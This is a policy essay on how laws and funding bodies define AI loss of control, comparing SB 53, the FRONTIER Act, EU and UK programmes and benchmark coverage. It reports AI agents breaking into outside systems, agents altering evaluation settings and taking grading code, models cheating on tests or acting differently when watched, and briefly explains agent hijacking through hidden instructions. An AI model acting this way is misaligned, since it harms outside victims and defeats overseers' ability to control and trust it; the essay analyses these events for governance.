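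| | Senators' bill, 2024 (expired) | SB 53 (in force) | FRONTIER Act, July version (not law) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Did either company's break-ins cause catastrophic harm?** | The bill set no harm threshold | No | No |
| **Must OpenAI report its agents' attack?** | No | Only if it counts as dangerous deception | Probably |
| **Must Anthropic report its models' break-ins?** | No | Probably not | Depends on the meaning of "loss of control" |

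Even a duty to report loss of control depends on the company noticing it. A developer that never checked its agents' activity might never learn enough to trigger the FRONTIER Act's 72-hour reporting deadline. The duty is therefore much more useful when companies also supervise their agents, which a misuse-only rule would not require.

### Near misses

Because of its injury condition, SB 53's clause on loss of control can treat two similar escapes differently. Suppose an agent escapes from the same test twice. The first time, it breaks into an online shop and copies some files. The second time, it breaks into a hospital and changes a prescription, injuring a patient. The clause requires a report only for the second escape, even though the agent behaved in much the same way both times. A report on the first escape might have helped to protect the patient.

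The state could still learn of near misses indirectly. A small incident can be evidence that a much larger one is foreseeable. A large developer would then have to consider the small incident when managing catastrophic risk, and might mention it in the regular summaries on internal use it sends the state. But the company would decide whether the incident was relevant, and officials might not hear about it for months.

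Stix and colleagues divide loss of control into three degrees: "deviation", which does some harm but is fairly easy to contain; "bounded" loss of control, which does great damage and is difficult to contain; and "strict" loss of control, which is permanent and could include human extinction. They separate deviation from the other two partly by the level of economic damage that US agencies use to identify national-level events. The 2026 break-ins look like deviations.

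Some people also worry that the public might stop taking the term "loss of control" seriously if officials applied it to every misbehaving agent. A law could avoid this by requiring short reports on less serious misbehavior and reserving the term, along with emergency powers, for worse events.

Meta's 2026 framework, by contrast, treats a serious failure of monitoring as an outcome to prevent, whether or not it has done any damage, and lists near misses among the reasons the company may add new risks to the framework. Under this approach, an unauthorised message board used by 1,200 agents would be worth investigating even if the agents had attacked nobody. Meta's formal definition is narrower, though, because it requires that people cannot feasibly regain control. The framework is also only a company policy, so it creates no general duty to tell the government about a near miss.

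The public learned about the 2026 break-ins anyway, because OpenAI and Anthropic both confirmed them. It helped that the attacks had outside victims who might have noticed them. Some incidents have no outside victims. *AI #195* (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of five agents that, on 19 July, ran commands on the company's own research computers, changed the settings of an evaluation and retrieved private grading code. If OpenAI had not disclosed this, outsiders would have had no obvious way to find out.

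## Evidence that definitions change AI safety work

In May 2025, the European Commission offered €1.8 million for work on loss of control, the same sum it offered for work on CBRN weapons. If EU officials had used the list of risks in the US senators' bill, which covered only weapons and cyberattacks, the loss-of-control contract would probably not exist. This is one of the few cases where we can trace a particular piece of AI safety work to an official category. More often, researchers work on a risk that some rule also names, and they may have started before anyone wrote the rule.

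The microbiologists who complained about biodefence funding had counted grants by subject before and after the anthrax letters. Nobody seems to have published a similar count for AI safety.

### The EU's tender for safety tests

The Commission's AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models and wanted outside specialists to help judge the models' risks. MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025) reported the tender on 2 May. The budgets below come from *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* (2025), a post by SamuelK, who helps organisations bid for EU contracts.

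| Part of the tender | Budget | One of the four risks named in the EU code? |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | €2.0 million | Yes |
| CBRN | €1.8 million | Yes |
| Loss of control | €1.8 million | Yes |
| Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million | Yes |
| Sociotechnical risks, such as discrimination | €1.2 million | No |
| Software for testing AI agents | €1.08 million | Not a risk |

These add up to €9.08 million, and the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* gives the same total. *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a July listing on the Romanian procurement site licitatia.ro, gives a value of €9.33 million, so the final budgets may have been slightly larger.

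The tasks are similar for all five risks. According to the European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, contractors hold workshops with the AI Office to work out how a harm could happen and what level of risk should cause concern. They then build new tests that only the Commission can use, fit existing public tests into the same scheme, and regularly brief officials on new models and incidents. Officials can also order more complex studies, such as ones that measure how much a model helps someone do something dangerous.

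The tender overlaps closely with the Code of Practice, but the final Code can't have caused this, because it came out two months after the tender opened. Drafts were already circulating, and the officials who planned the tender presumably knew them. The tender and the Code probably both reflect the AI Office's existing view of the main risks. That would still count as a definition directing money, but officials were using their working categories to direct it before any text was finished.

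It is harder to tell how much the contracts changed what researchers do. The Irish Times' *‘You should freak out’* (2026) found in procurement records that the Commission had hired METR, an AI evaluator, to help regulators spot signs of models evading human oversight. Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI progress, also won a contract on loss of control. But METR's purpose was already to study whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents, and METR says the EU contract provides a small part of its income, most of which comes from donations. The contract did not turn METR towards a new subject, though it probably got the Commission some tests and briefings it would not otherwise have had.

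The CBRN contract may have done more to change what people work on. In *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, FAR.AI (2026) announced that it would lead this work for three years. FAR.AI does general research on making AI systems trustworthy, so some of its staff may now be working on weapons risks instead of something else. Its partners include SecureBio, which assesses biological threats and would have done so anyway. SecureBio (2026) calls this its second major government contract for biological evaluations, after one from the US government's AI centre.

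FAR.AI is also a subcontractor on harmful manipulation, and the testing company EquiStamp appears both in FAR.AI's consortium and in the Irish Times' account of the loss-of-control work. If a few small organisations do most of this work, a new contract on one risk may take people away from work on another, at least until they can hire. The same could have happened to bacteriologists after 2001. Checking whether the AI contracts had this effect would require knowing what each organisation's staff worked on before and after the awards, which none of the winners has disclosed.

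SamuelK had worried that the money would go to standard consultancies that knew the paperwork but not the subject. Specialists won the weapons and loss-of-control work, while Technopolis Group, a policy consultancy, announced in *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office* (2026) that it would work on sociotechnical risks. The sums are small. If the loss-of-control contract also lasts three years, it is worth about €600,000 a year, enough for only a handful of researchers.

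### British grants without a legal definition

Britain has spent far more on the same problem without a law that defines catastrophic AI risk. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 to fund research on making AI systems behave as people intend and on keeping them under control. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes what happened to the applications:

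| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Applications | More than 800, from 466 institutions in 42 countries |
| Shortlisted | 101 |
| Funded | 60 |

The British fund grew from £15 million to £27 million, which is about £450,000 per project. In 2025 it therefore offered researchers much more public money for work on loss of control than the EU's tender did, even though the EU had a law and a code of practice behind its tender.

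To qualify for the programme, a project had to address one of two questions, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas*: how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they try to, or how to design systems that don't try. A study of whether chatbots help people make nerve gas would not have qualified. The institute had a separate Challenge Fund for subjects such as cyberattacks and misuse. That fund offered grants of up to £200,000, according to the institute's *Grants*, while the largest alignment grants were five times that size.

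The UK's AI Security Institute launched its big alignment programme in July 2025, five months after the government changed "Safety" to "Security" in its name. The change had looked like a move towards weapons and crime, but the institute described alignment research as protecting "our collective security" from misaligned AI. Officials who want to keep funding a subject can often find a way to describe it in the current vocabulary.

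Researchers can do the same. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford won a grant to make the training of AI models more predictable, which could help people steer a model towards safer behaviour. But predictable training is useful to anyone who trains a model, and Silverstein and Ganguli might have studied it without an alignment fund. Anyone who counts alignment projects by reading their summaries will have the same trouble as people who counted biodefence grants that mentioned plague.

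Some of the money also comes from outside the government. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* puts OpenAI's contribution at £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and several philanthropic funds also support the programme. Some of these funders might have spent their money on similar research elsewhere.

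The 41 shortlisted projects that didn't receive grants could help show whether the grants changed which research was done. Someone could ask all 101 shortlisted teams two years later whether they had done the research they proposed. The grants would have changed little if most of the unsuccessful teams had done the research anyway, but probably mattered a great deal if most had dropped the idea. The funded proposals were presumably better on average, so the fairest comparison would be between those that only just succeeded and those that only just failed. This would measure the effect of the money, but not whether officials offered it because of how they defined the risk.

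A wide scope doesn't guarantee that a programme will continue either. The government promised a second round for the summer of 2026, but the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme as unlikely that year. The institute does expect to offer other academic grants.

### What the US centre published

The United States is a better place to look for an effect because the Commerce Department changed its AI testing body's priorities on a known date. In June 2025, the department renamed the US AI Safety Institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also told the centre to evaluate American and adversary AI systems and assess the state of international AI competition. The department did not mention loss of control.

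Nine months later, the centre described its priorities differently. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), a presentation by the standards agency that houses the centre, lists five: helping AI spread through the US economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. The list no longer names biology or chemistry.

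| Subject | Official priority | Examples of the centre's public work |
|---|---|---|
| Security of AI systems | June 2025 and March 2026 | Research on the hijacking of AI agents, and on competitions to attack AI models |
| Competition with China | June 2025 (as "adversary" AI) and March 2026 | Evaluations of the Chinese models DeepSeek, Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-5.2 |
| Biological weapons | June 2025 | The contract with SecureBio, but no prominent report |
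| Chemical weapons | June 2025 | No prominent report |
| Models that cheat in tests | Neither | A research article on how models cheat and what the centre learned |

Competition with China, a priority on both dates, has therefore produced much more visible work than biological or chemical weapons, though only part of that work concerns catastrophic risk. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared the company's models with American ones on performance, cost, security and adoption, and also warned about censorship. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* judged that model the most capable from China at the time of its release.

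Some of the work began before the priorities changed, so the change doesn't explain why it started. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in an email or website so that an AI agent reading it will, for example, send the attacker private data. NIST calls agent hijacking a key area of focus, but the centre had published research on it in January 2025, before the department announced the new priorities.

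NIST's *CAISI Research Blog* covers how AI agents cheat on evaluations, getting good scores without doing what the evaluators intended. This behaviour worries people who study loss of control, although CAISI seems to study it to get accurate results. Even a centre that cares only about hacking has to know whether a model really hacked the target or exploited a flaw in the test. Some research relevant to loss of control will therefore continue under a narrow definition of catastrophic risk, provided it also helps with the risks the definition still covers.

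The centre's publications are probably an incomplete record of its work. A report on which models can help make a pathogen would be dangerous to publish in full, so biology could be taking up far more staff time than the publications suggest. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the centre, now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has stopped publishing its research, and describes it as tiny and without a permanent leader. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), its staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office.

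The UK AI Security Institute has a wider remit than the US centre and publishes on a wider range of risks, as one would expect if remits matter. In May 2026, it published a report on whether AI systems will become harder to oversee, as well as work on how quickly models are getting better at hacking on their own. But it also has more than 100 technical staff, and a small office with a wide remit might have published no more on loss of control than the US centre did.

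Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* notes that the White House had called for similar research funding a week before the British launch. The American government apparently considered this compatible with leaving the risk off its own testing centre's list.

### Counting the questions in AI tests

The most detailed numbers come from *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025), a study of benchmarks, the standard sets of questions that developers use to compare models. The study measured how many of these questions test the abilities and tendencies listed in the EU's Code of Practice. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues chose six benchmarks with 194,955 questions in total and had an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, label each question. A question could receive several labels.

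| What the question tests | Questions |
|---|---|
| Tendency to state false things as fact | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Ability to carry out cyberattacks | 31 |
| Knowledge of CBRN threats | 17 |
| Power-seeking or resistance to changed goals | 15 |
| Ability to act autonomously | 5 |
| Ability to evade human oversight | 0 |
| Ability to copy or improve itself | 0 |
| Ability to do AI research on its own | 0 |

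Prandi and colleagues then grouped the labels under the Code's four risks. They put coverage of loss of control at 0.4%, cyber offence at 0.8%, CBRN at 1.7% and harmful manipulation at 88.2%.

The zeros are more reliable than these percentages. Of the 844 labels counted towards loss of control, 813 are for "misalignment", leaving only 31 others, and most of the "misalignment" questions test knowledge of ethical theories from philosophy exams. The CBRN figure has a similar problem, because more than half of it comes from a label for using abilities in harmful ways. Gemini gave that label to 1,852 of the 2,500 very hard, expert-written questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It is hard to believe that three quarters of an academic exam tests whether a model is inclined to do harm. The 88.2% for manipulation adds up labels, so a question with two relevant labels counts twice. A few totals also differ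 between the paper's tables, such as 104,640 and 106,680 for false statements, but not by enough to matter.

Human experts labelled a sample of 597 questions to check Gemini's work. Agreement was good, at 0.75 for abilities and 0.82 for tendencies, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The sample could not show whether Gemini recognises rare subjects. There were only 31 cyberattack questions among nearly 195,000, so a random sample of 597 would usually contain none. Still, Gemini probably did not miss many questions about evading oversight, because exam questions are a poor way to test it. To find out whether a model would switch off its monitor, a tester has to give it a monitor and a reason to switch it off.

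The benchmarks in the study mostly test knowledge, reasoning and bias, and neglect catastrophic risks of every kind. Questions on weapons and cyberattacks are almost as rare as questions on loss of control, so the study doesn't support the claim that the field neglects loss of control and concentrates on misuse instead.

The choice of benchmarks also affected the result. Prandi and colleagues reviewed documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google to see which benchmarks the companies used. The six benchmarks include Humanity's Last Exam, which none of the five companies reported, but not the SecureBio tests that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported. The study also leaves out confidential evaluations by groups such as METR. Prandi and colleagues reply that confidential tests don't help the public hold companies to account, which is a good argument about disclosure but doesn't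 establish how much testing companies do.

The study is best treated as a baseline for measuring the Code's effect. It came out in August 2025, a month after the final Code, but all six benchmarks are older than the Code. If someone repeated the study with the tests that developers report now, a rise in the counts that were zero would be consistent with the Code having had an effect. Nobody appears to have published such an update. An update should include tests of AI agents, because a count of exam questions alone could still be zero even if companies were running thousands of experiments on evading oversight.

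### What companies tested before the laws

Some developers looked for loss of control well before any legislature named it. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 with a system card, a document that describes a model's tests and risks. The card reported that outside researchers had checked whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources. The group that ran this test later became METR.

By September 2025, the main categories were common across the industry. In a paper dated six days before California's governor signed SB 53, Chin found that leading companies' safety frameworks generally included tests for dangerous capabilities, and that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, considered three kinds of threat to be matters of consensus.

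| Document | Weapons | Cyberattacks | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's framework, early 2025 | Chemical and biological | Yes | No |
| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | CBRN | Yes | Yes |
| Frontier Model Forum's consensus, by September 2025 | CBRN | Yes | "Advanced autonomous behavior" |
| SB 53, signed September 2025 | CBRN | Yes, without human oversight | Evading control |
| Meta's framework, April 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

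If a company's 2026 framework covers the same three dangers as SB 53, that is very weak evidence that the law changed anything. Stix and colleagues mention that Google DeepMind had already promised to assess abilities that could "undermine human control", and that OpenAI had discussed loss of control in its system cards. For companies like these, the law more likely affected how much they publish and how easily they can stop.

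Meta is a better test, because it added loss of control as a risk after the law took effect. But Meta attributed the change to more autonomous models, and the timing is only weak evidence of the law's influence, since a company worried about compliance had reason to act before January. Meta had also declined to sign the EU's Code in 2025, so the Code probably didn't oblige it to do anything. The law may have contributed, but we can't tell how much from one company whose models were improving at the same time.

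Frameworks are also only plans. System cards come closer to showing what a company did, but two companies can report on the same category after doing very different amounts of work. In the documents Prandi and colleagues reviewed, all five companies reported results on the same general knowledge test, while only two reported SecureBio's biology tests. Meta reported testing its Muse Spark model for loss of control, but that could mean two weeks of work or six months. A useful comparison would record, for each model, which experiments the company ran on each risk, how many people worked on them, and whether the results delayed or changed the release. Companies rarely publish the last two.

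### Influence in both directions

METR's history shows how hard it is to tell whether an official definition led to safety work or the work came first. The group prototyped a way for developers to strengthen their safeguards as tests found more dangerous abilities, and METR notes that many developers have since adopted policies built on this idea. SB 53 then required large developers to publish similar frameworks. The European Commission included loss of control in its tender and hired METR to help assess it. The contract alone is weak evidence that the EU's definition created work for METR, because METR had helped create the practice that regulators were adopting.

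Some of the same experts describe the risks for governments, advise funders and do the research. Yoshua Bengio led the *International AI Safety Report*, sits on the advisory board of Britain's Alignment Project, and founded LawZero, a non-profit that received a grant from the Alignment Project. This overlap is not necessarily improper, since relatively few people know the subject well, but it means that the official wording and the research will tend to match even if neither caused the other.

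A definition still matters once it is in a law. A company that voluntarily tests for loss of control can stop when a competitor is about to release a better model. Under SB 53, it would have to explain the gap in its framework or risk breaking its published commitments. If the law's main effect is to keep existing work going, a comparison of frameworks before and after 2026 will show almost no change, and someone could wrongly conclude that the law did nothing.

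### What would count as better evidence

SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to publish a framework only if their annual revenue is above $500 million, so researchers could learn more by comparing companies above and below that threshold. There may be only a few companies to compare, however, and one with $600 million in revenue usually has more safety staff than one with $100 million, with or without a law.

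California could make it easier for outsiders to compare companies' reports by asking companies to describe their tests in a standard form. Whether to do so is one of the state's choices in implementing the law, and Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that these choices will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad. Even a simple table from each developer, showing how many staff worked on each risk every year since 2023, would be more informative than another set of frameworks.

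The timing of the new rules is a more basic problem. Models became more autonomous in the same years that lawmakers began to name loss of control, so either change could have led companies to work on it. Removing a category from the definition would make the two explanations easier to separate. If Congress replaced the state laws with a definition limited to weapons and cyberattacks, the legal pressure to work on loss of control would fall while models kept improving. If companies then cut that work, the definition would be the most likely reason. If they carried on as before, it probably never had much influence on them.

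The June 2025 change at the US centre is the closest thing so far to a test of whether definitions change safety work, because officials named three dangers and left out loss of control. The centre's internal records would be better evidence than its publications, because they would show how many people worked on each subject before and after the change.

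## Arguments for narrow and broad definitions in AI law

California's legislators made SB 53 narrower to win over its opponents. According to the California Assembly's analysis, they dropped a plan for independent audits from 2030, raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, and merged a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into the one for catastrophic risk. They kept loss of control in that definition. Congress could leave it out of a federal definition, and there are serious arguments for doing so.

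### Measuring the danger

MIRI wants the law to cover loss of control but concedes that tests for this risk are harder to design than tests for misuse. An evaluator can count how often a model tries to disable its monitor in an artificial setting, but nobody knows how to turn that count into a probability of disaster. A legislator might reasonably prefer to require tests whose results officials can interpret.

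*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that most work on loss of control never defines control, so it is unclear what people would be losing. It adds that people can lose control without an AI system gaining any. For example, a faulty model might crash the software that runs an electricity grid. Neither the operators nor the model would then control the grid, and a tester looking only for power-seeking would have missed the danger.

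Help with weapons is also hard to measure. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, review several attempts:

| Study | Result |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, 100 participants planning biological threats | At most a mild gain from GPT-4 over the internet alone, not statistically significant |
| RAND, teams planning attacks | No significant difference in how workable the plans were |
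| Randomised trial, 153 participants doing laboratory tasks | No significant improvement for novices, but modest progress on intermediate steps |
| 2026 study, eight sets of computer-based tasks | Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet |

One could use this table to argue either that AI helps a great deal or that it hardly helps at all. Chan and colleagues warn against comparing the results directly, because the studies tested different things. They also find that developers and policymakers have no clear, consistent boundaries for the most dangerous biological capabilities. Even so, SB 53, the RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act all cover biological weapons.

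Loss of control is still the harder case, because researchers who study weapons broadly agree on what the harm would look like, even though they disagree about how much a model helps. This difference is a good reason not to write a particular test for loss of control into a statute, but a weaker reason to leave the risk out, since a company can measure its own safeguards without knowing what a model is inclined to do. For example, it could time a shutdown of all its agents, or plant examples of bad behaviour and count how many its monitors catch.

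### Disagreement about how likely it is

An earlier California Assembly analysis of SB 53 reports that critics of AI safety consider the evidence too limited to justify regulation and think premature safeguards could stifle innovation. It contrasts this view with the "evidence dilemma" described in the *International AI Safety Report*: early measures may prove unnecessary, but waiting for strong evidence may leave society unprepared.

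The dispute over definitions continued after the break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026. Mike Masnick, in an August post on Techdirt's *9th circuit* page, objected to describing the agents as rogue. He thought they were doing "literally what they were asked to do", which was to accomplish a goal by any means necessary. On this view, the companies gave careless instructions and built weak barriers, and neither problem requires a new category of risk.

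Masnick is right that the break-ins can be explained without imagining a rebellious machine. But an agent can be out of control while pursuing the goal it was given. If a sales manager tells an employee to win a contract and the employee bribes the customer, the company has a control problem even though the employee pursued the assigned goal. Masnick's objection is stronger against the wording of SB 53, since "evading" control suggests a motive the agent may not have.

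How much the low or disputed probability matters depends on what the law does. SB 53 mostly requires companies to explain how they assess and manage a risk, which is a modest demand even if the risk proves tiny. An order to stop developing a model, which the FRONTIER Act would allow, could cost a company billions of dollars. It makes sense to require much stronger evidence before using that power, which is harder to do when a single definition triggers both duties.

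### Vague duties in court

Under the US Constitution, laws that punish people must give fair notice of what they prohibit or require. Elon Musk's xAI, now called SpaceXAI, relied on this rule when it challenged AB 2013, a California law that makes developers publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. The company argued that this phrase and the word "dataset" were unconstitutionally vague. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to block the law. According to AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta*, the judge reasoned that the statute clarifies the phrase by listing what a summary must include, such as the sources and number of data points. The ruling was preliminary, but it suggests that examples can keep a general term from being unconstitutionally vague.

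SB 53 gives no such list for evading control, so a developer could plausibly argue that it can't tell which events the law covers. But it could say much the same about "expert-level" help with weapons. Defining loss of control would address the complaint at least as well as deleting the category.

The free speech claim is a bigger legal threat. SpaceXAI also argues that AB 2013 violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak, and by July 2026 it had taken the case to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains that much depends on how strictly the judges examine the law. SpaceXAI wants strict scrutiny, which would require the state to show that the law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. The trial judge used an intermediate test, and California wants one that is easier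 for the state to meet. A broad free speech ruling for the company could endanger the disclosure rules in SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, but a ruling on vagueness would probably do them less damage. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer whose organisation filed a brief supporting California, thought the courts were likely to favour the state.

In November, a three-judge panel of the same appeals court ruled on two other California disclosure laws. The panel let the state require large companies to disclose their own greenhouse gas emissions and those from the energy they buy, but blocked the state from requiring reports on indirect emissions and on the financial risks of climate change (Stempel, 2026, *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws*).

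The Ninth Circuit's reasoning about California's climate disclosure laws could matter for AI, although the case was not about AI. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the court distinguished between a law requiring facts about past emissions and a law requiring reports on climate risk. The risk reports required companies to make predictions, such as about future legislation and damage to their reputations, and to make value judgements on a politically contested subject. The court applied strict scrutiny to the risk-report law and found that it probably violated the First Amendment. It did not make a final ruling on either law.

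A developer could say that SB 53 also requires it to predict uncertain harms and judge how much risk is acceptable. California could reply that a company describing its own product's dangers, and what it does about them, is more like a factory reporting its emissions. It is hard to predict which argument would win. Leaving loss of control out of the definition wouldn't avoid the dispute, because estimating the chance of bioterrorism is also a prediction. But loss of control may be easier to challenge, because experts disagree about it more.

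If courts extend the climate ruling to AI, the legally safest duties would be to disclose facts, such as which tests a company ran and whether an agent broke out of one. The court also suggested that California could regulate emissions directly instead of making companies write about climate risk. Similarly, a law that requires a working shutdown system might survive a free speech challenge more easily than one that requires companies to write about shutdown. But transparency rules were meant to be the milder option, and companies would presumably fight direct regulation harder in the legislature.

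Vague duties can also fail without anyone going to court. In an entry on SB 53 in *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Adams, Bogen and colleagues, 2026), a handbook on legal definitions of AI, Miranda Bogen warns that if a law asks for documents that are too narrow or not detailed enough, companies can comply "performatively" without changing how they work. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025) argues that SB 53 doesn't require a company that finds a substantial catastrophic risk in a model to reduce it. This slightly overstates the problem, since a company must keep any promise it makes in its framework to reduce such risks, though it decides what to promise.

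### The burden on harmless work

A definition of loss of control can easily become too broad. Stix and colleagues quote the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, which includes any AI system that "deviates from rules established by human designers or operators". A shop's chatbot that offers a customer an unauthorised discount would qualify. The bill would have the Department of Energy evaluate how likely such events are, and the broad wording does little harm there. In a law on incident reports, the same wording would produce a huge number of reports. If officials used it to suspend models, they could repeat the tuberculosis suspensions of 2025.

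OpenAI and industry groups such as Chamber of Progress opposed the obligations in SB 53, while Anthropic endorsed the bill. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote it, addressed the burden by limiting who had to comply, saying he wanted to reach only "a small number of well-resourced companies". Illinois's SB 315 uses similar limits on revenue and computing power, and the law firm Akerman estimates that it covers perhaps a dozen companies. A start-up that builds a product on one of those companies' models has no duties under SB 315.

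A law can cover many kinds of risk and still apply to very few companies, all of which can afford to study one more danger. This removes much of the objection to a broad definition, but such a law does not cover a smaller company with a dangerous model.

Another way to avoid burdening ordinary software is not to define AI at all. In the closing chapter of the same handbook, Nicholas Garcia points out that discrimination, unsafe products and deception are older than AI, and that laws against these harms may last longer than laws about a technology. This approach makes sense for misuse, since it matters little whether a thief used a chatbot, but it suits loss of control less well. Masnick describes a Ninth Circuit ruling that, under the federal hacking law, a person and not the AI agent is the one accessing a computer, which leaves courts to work out which person. If an agent breaks into a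 company's computers and nobody wanted it to, a law written for human intruders may not fit anyone involved.

### What carries over from biology

Grinbaum and Adomaitis raise the objection that AI shouldn't be treated like biology because people make AI systems, whereas harmful pathogens usually exist in nature. They answer that the altered bird flu viruses did not exist in nature either. That is a fair reply, but other differences between AI and biology matter more to someone writing a law.

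US life-science policy mostly works through grants, so an agency can refuse to fund an experiment before anyone has made the virus. AI companies use their own money, so governments need a statute to regulate them. Biology never got a statute that covered privately funded research. Epstein notes that Congress could have extended oversight to all research on enhanced pandemic pathogens in a 2022 law, but limited it to federally funded work. California's rules for private AI developers therefore already go further in this respect than US dual-use policy did, but lawmakers can't threaten to withhold grants from these developers.

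Biologists had to predict the result of an experiment before doing it, whereas an AI company can test the finished model. The company still has to guess how the model will behave with new tools and millions of users, and a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, which a virus can't do. If the company has already published the weights, a bad test result may come too late, because other people have copies.

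A list of pathogens names materials, and the nearest equivalent for AI is probably training data. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, propose controlling newly created biological data that could teach a model to design dangerous viruses. They divide data into five levels:

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Main control |
|---|---|---|
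| 0 | Anything not covered below, which includes the vast majority of biological data | None required |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with records of who used the data |
| 2 | Traits such as host range, in viral families that could cause pandemics in animals | Identity checks |
| 3 | Transmissibility, virulence and resistance to treatment, in families likely to infect people | Approval of each use, in a secure computing environment |
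| 4 | Changes that make potential pandemic viruses worse than their natural forms | Screening in advance, with the strictest security |

Some evidence suggests that withholding data could work. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, left out viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms, and the model did poorly on tasks involving human viruses. Chan and colleagues report that researchers later restored a modest ability to spot dangerous variants by training the model further on 110 viruses. Leaving data out is therefore not enough if others can add it back, but the result also supports the idea that the data matter. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models predict viral fitness from genetic sequences alone, so their levels may need revising.

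A similar list for loss of control is hard to imagine, because a model could copy itself or switch off a monitor using ordinary programming knowledge, which nobody can restrict. The seven effects in the old biology policies are a better guide because they described results. The EU code takes a similar approach in its examples of how people might lose control.

But translating the seven effects directly would be a mistake. In Grinbaum and Adomaitis's direct translation, the first effect includes generating persuasive disinformation, which almost any capable chatbot can do. The official definition of DURC also depends on other people misapplying the results, so a legislator who copied it into an AI law would limit that law's definition to misuse, perhaps without noticing.

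The lessons about who decides, and what follows from the decision, apply much better to AI. After four reviews under the 2017 rules on enhanced pathogens, people could not tell how much research had gone unflagged, and there would be the same doubt about AI incidents if a company decided for itself which ones to report. The tuberculosis suspensions showed that a broad definition does most harm when officials stop every borderline case, and that would be equally true of AI models. Oversight is easier in AI in one respect, because an office that oversees a dozen companies can read everything they submit, which nobody could do for all the biology laboratories in the United States.

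### Ways to write a better definition

A legislator who wants to include loss of control could name the outcome and then give examples. The law might cover a model that people can no longer reliably direct or shut down, "for example because it has copied itself to an outside server". The ruling on AB 2013 suggests that courts would find this clearer than the general phrase alone. But companies may treat the examples as a complete list and stop looking for anything else. Bloomfield and colleagues also show how hard it is to be precise. They criticise "reasonably anticipated" as vague, yet they use it to define each of their top four levels. They call these definitions preliminary, and want a board of experts to replace them with specific viral families, types of data and quantities.

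Uncertain cases could go into a second tier with lighter duties. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) argues for a narrow definition for emergency response, limited to cases where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible", so that responders concentrate on catastrophes. Stix and colleagues' milder category, deviation, could trigger a short report instead. However, companies would have an incentive to put their own incidents in the lower tier, and lawyers would argue about where the line between tiers falls, as they may over "substantial risk" in the 2026 biology policy.

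Near misses are easier to report if the law describes events and leaves out motives. A company could have to report any agent that enters an outside system without permission, disables a monitor, or keeps working after an order to stop. Nobody would need to decide whether the agent had gone rogue, so Masnick's objection would matter less. The reports would also be mostly factual, which may help in court. The main drawback is the number of reports. If 700 agents join one attack, the law has to specify whether that counts as one incident or 700, and it probably needs a minimum level of seriousness for reporting.

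Someone other than the developer could check how it classified its models and incidents. For pathogen data, Bloomfield and colleagues would let the lead scientist make the first decision, preferably with a simple tool. A committee would review that decision by a guaranteed deadline, and an independent Pathogen Data Board or its delegates would take some of the more worrying cases. Scientists could appeal to an independent body. The rules would also cover privately funded scientists. Bloomfield and colleagues want an arbiter that is neither hostile to scientists nor made up of the people who fund them.

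This is probably the most useful idea to borrow, and one of the most expensive. The secure computing environments in the plan would need public money so that small laboratories could use them, and AI regulators would need staff who understand frontier models, a skill companies pay very well for. Reviews can also be slow. Bloomfield and colleagues report that NIH committees can take months to decide who may use human genetic data. Companies may object as well. SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required yearly independent audits, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The final version of SB 53 does not require any audits.

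Regulators can update a definition faster than a legislature can if the statute leaves the technical detail to them. An early version of SB 53 would have let California's attorney general adjust which developers the bill covered. The final law instead has the Department of Technology send the legislature recommendations every year, so an outdated definition stays in force until legislators act.

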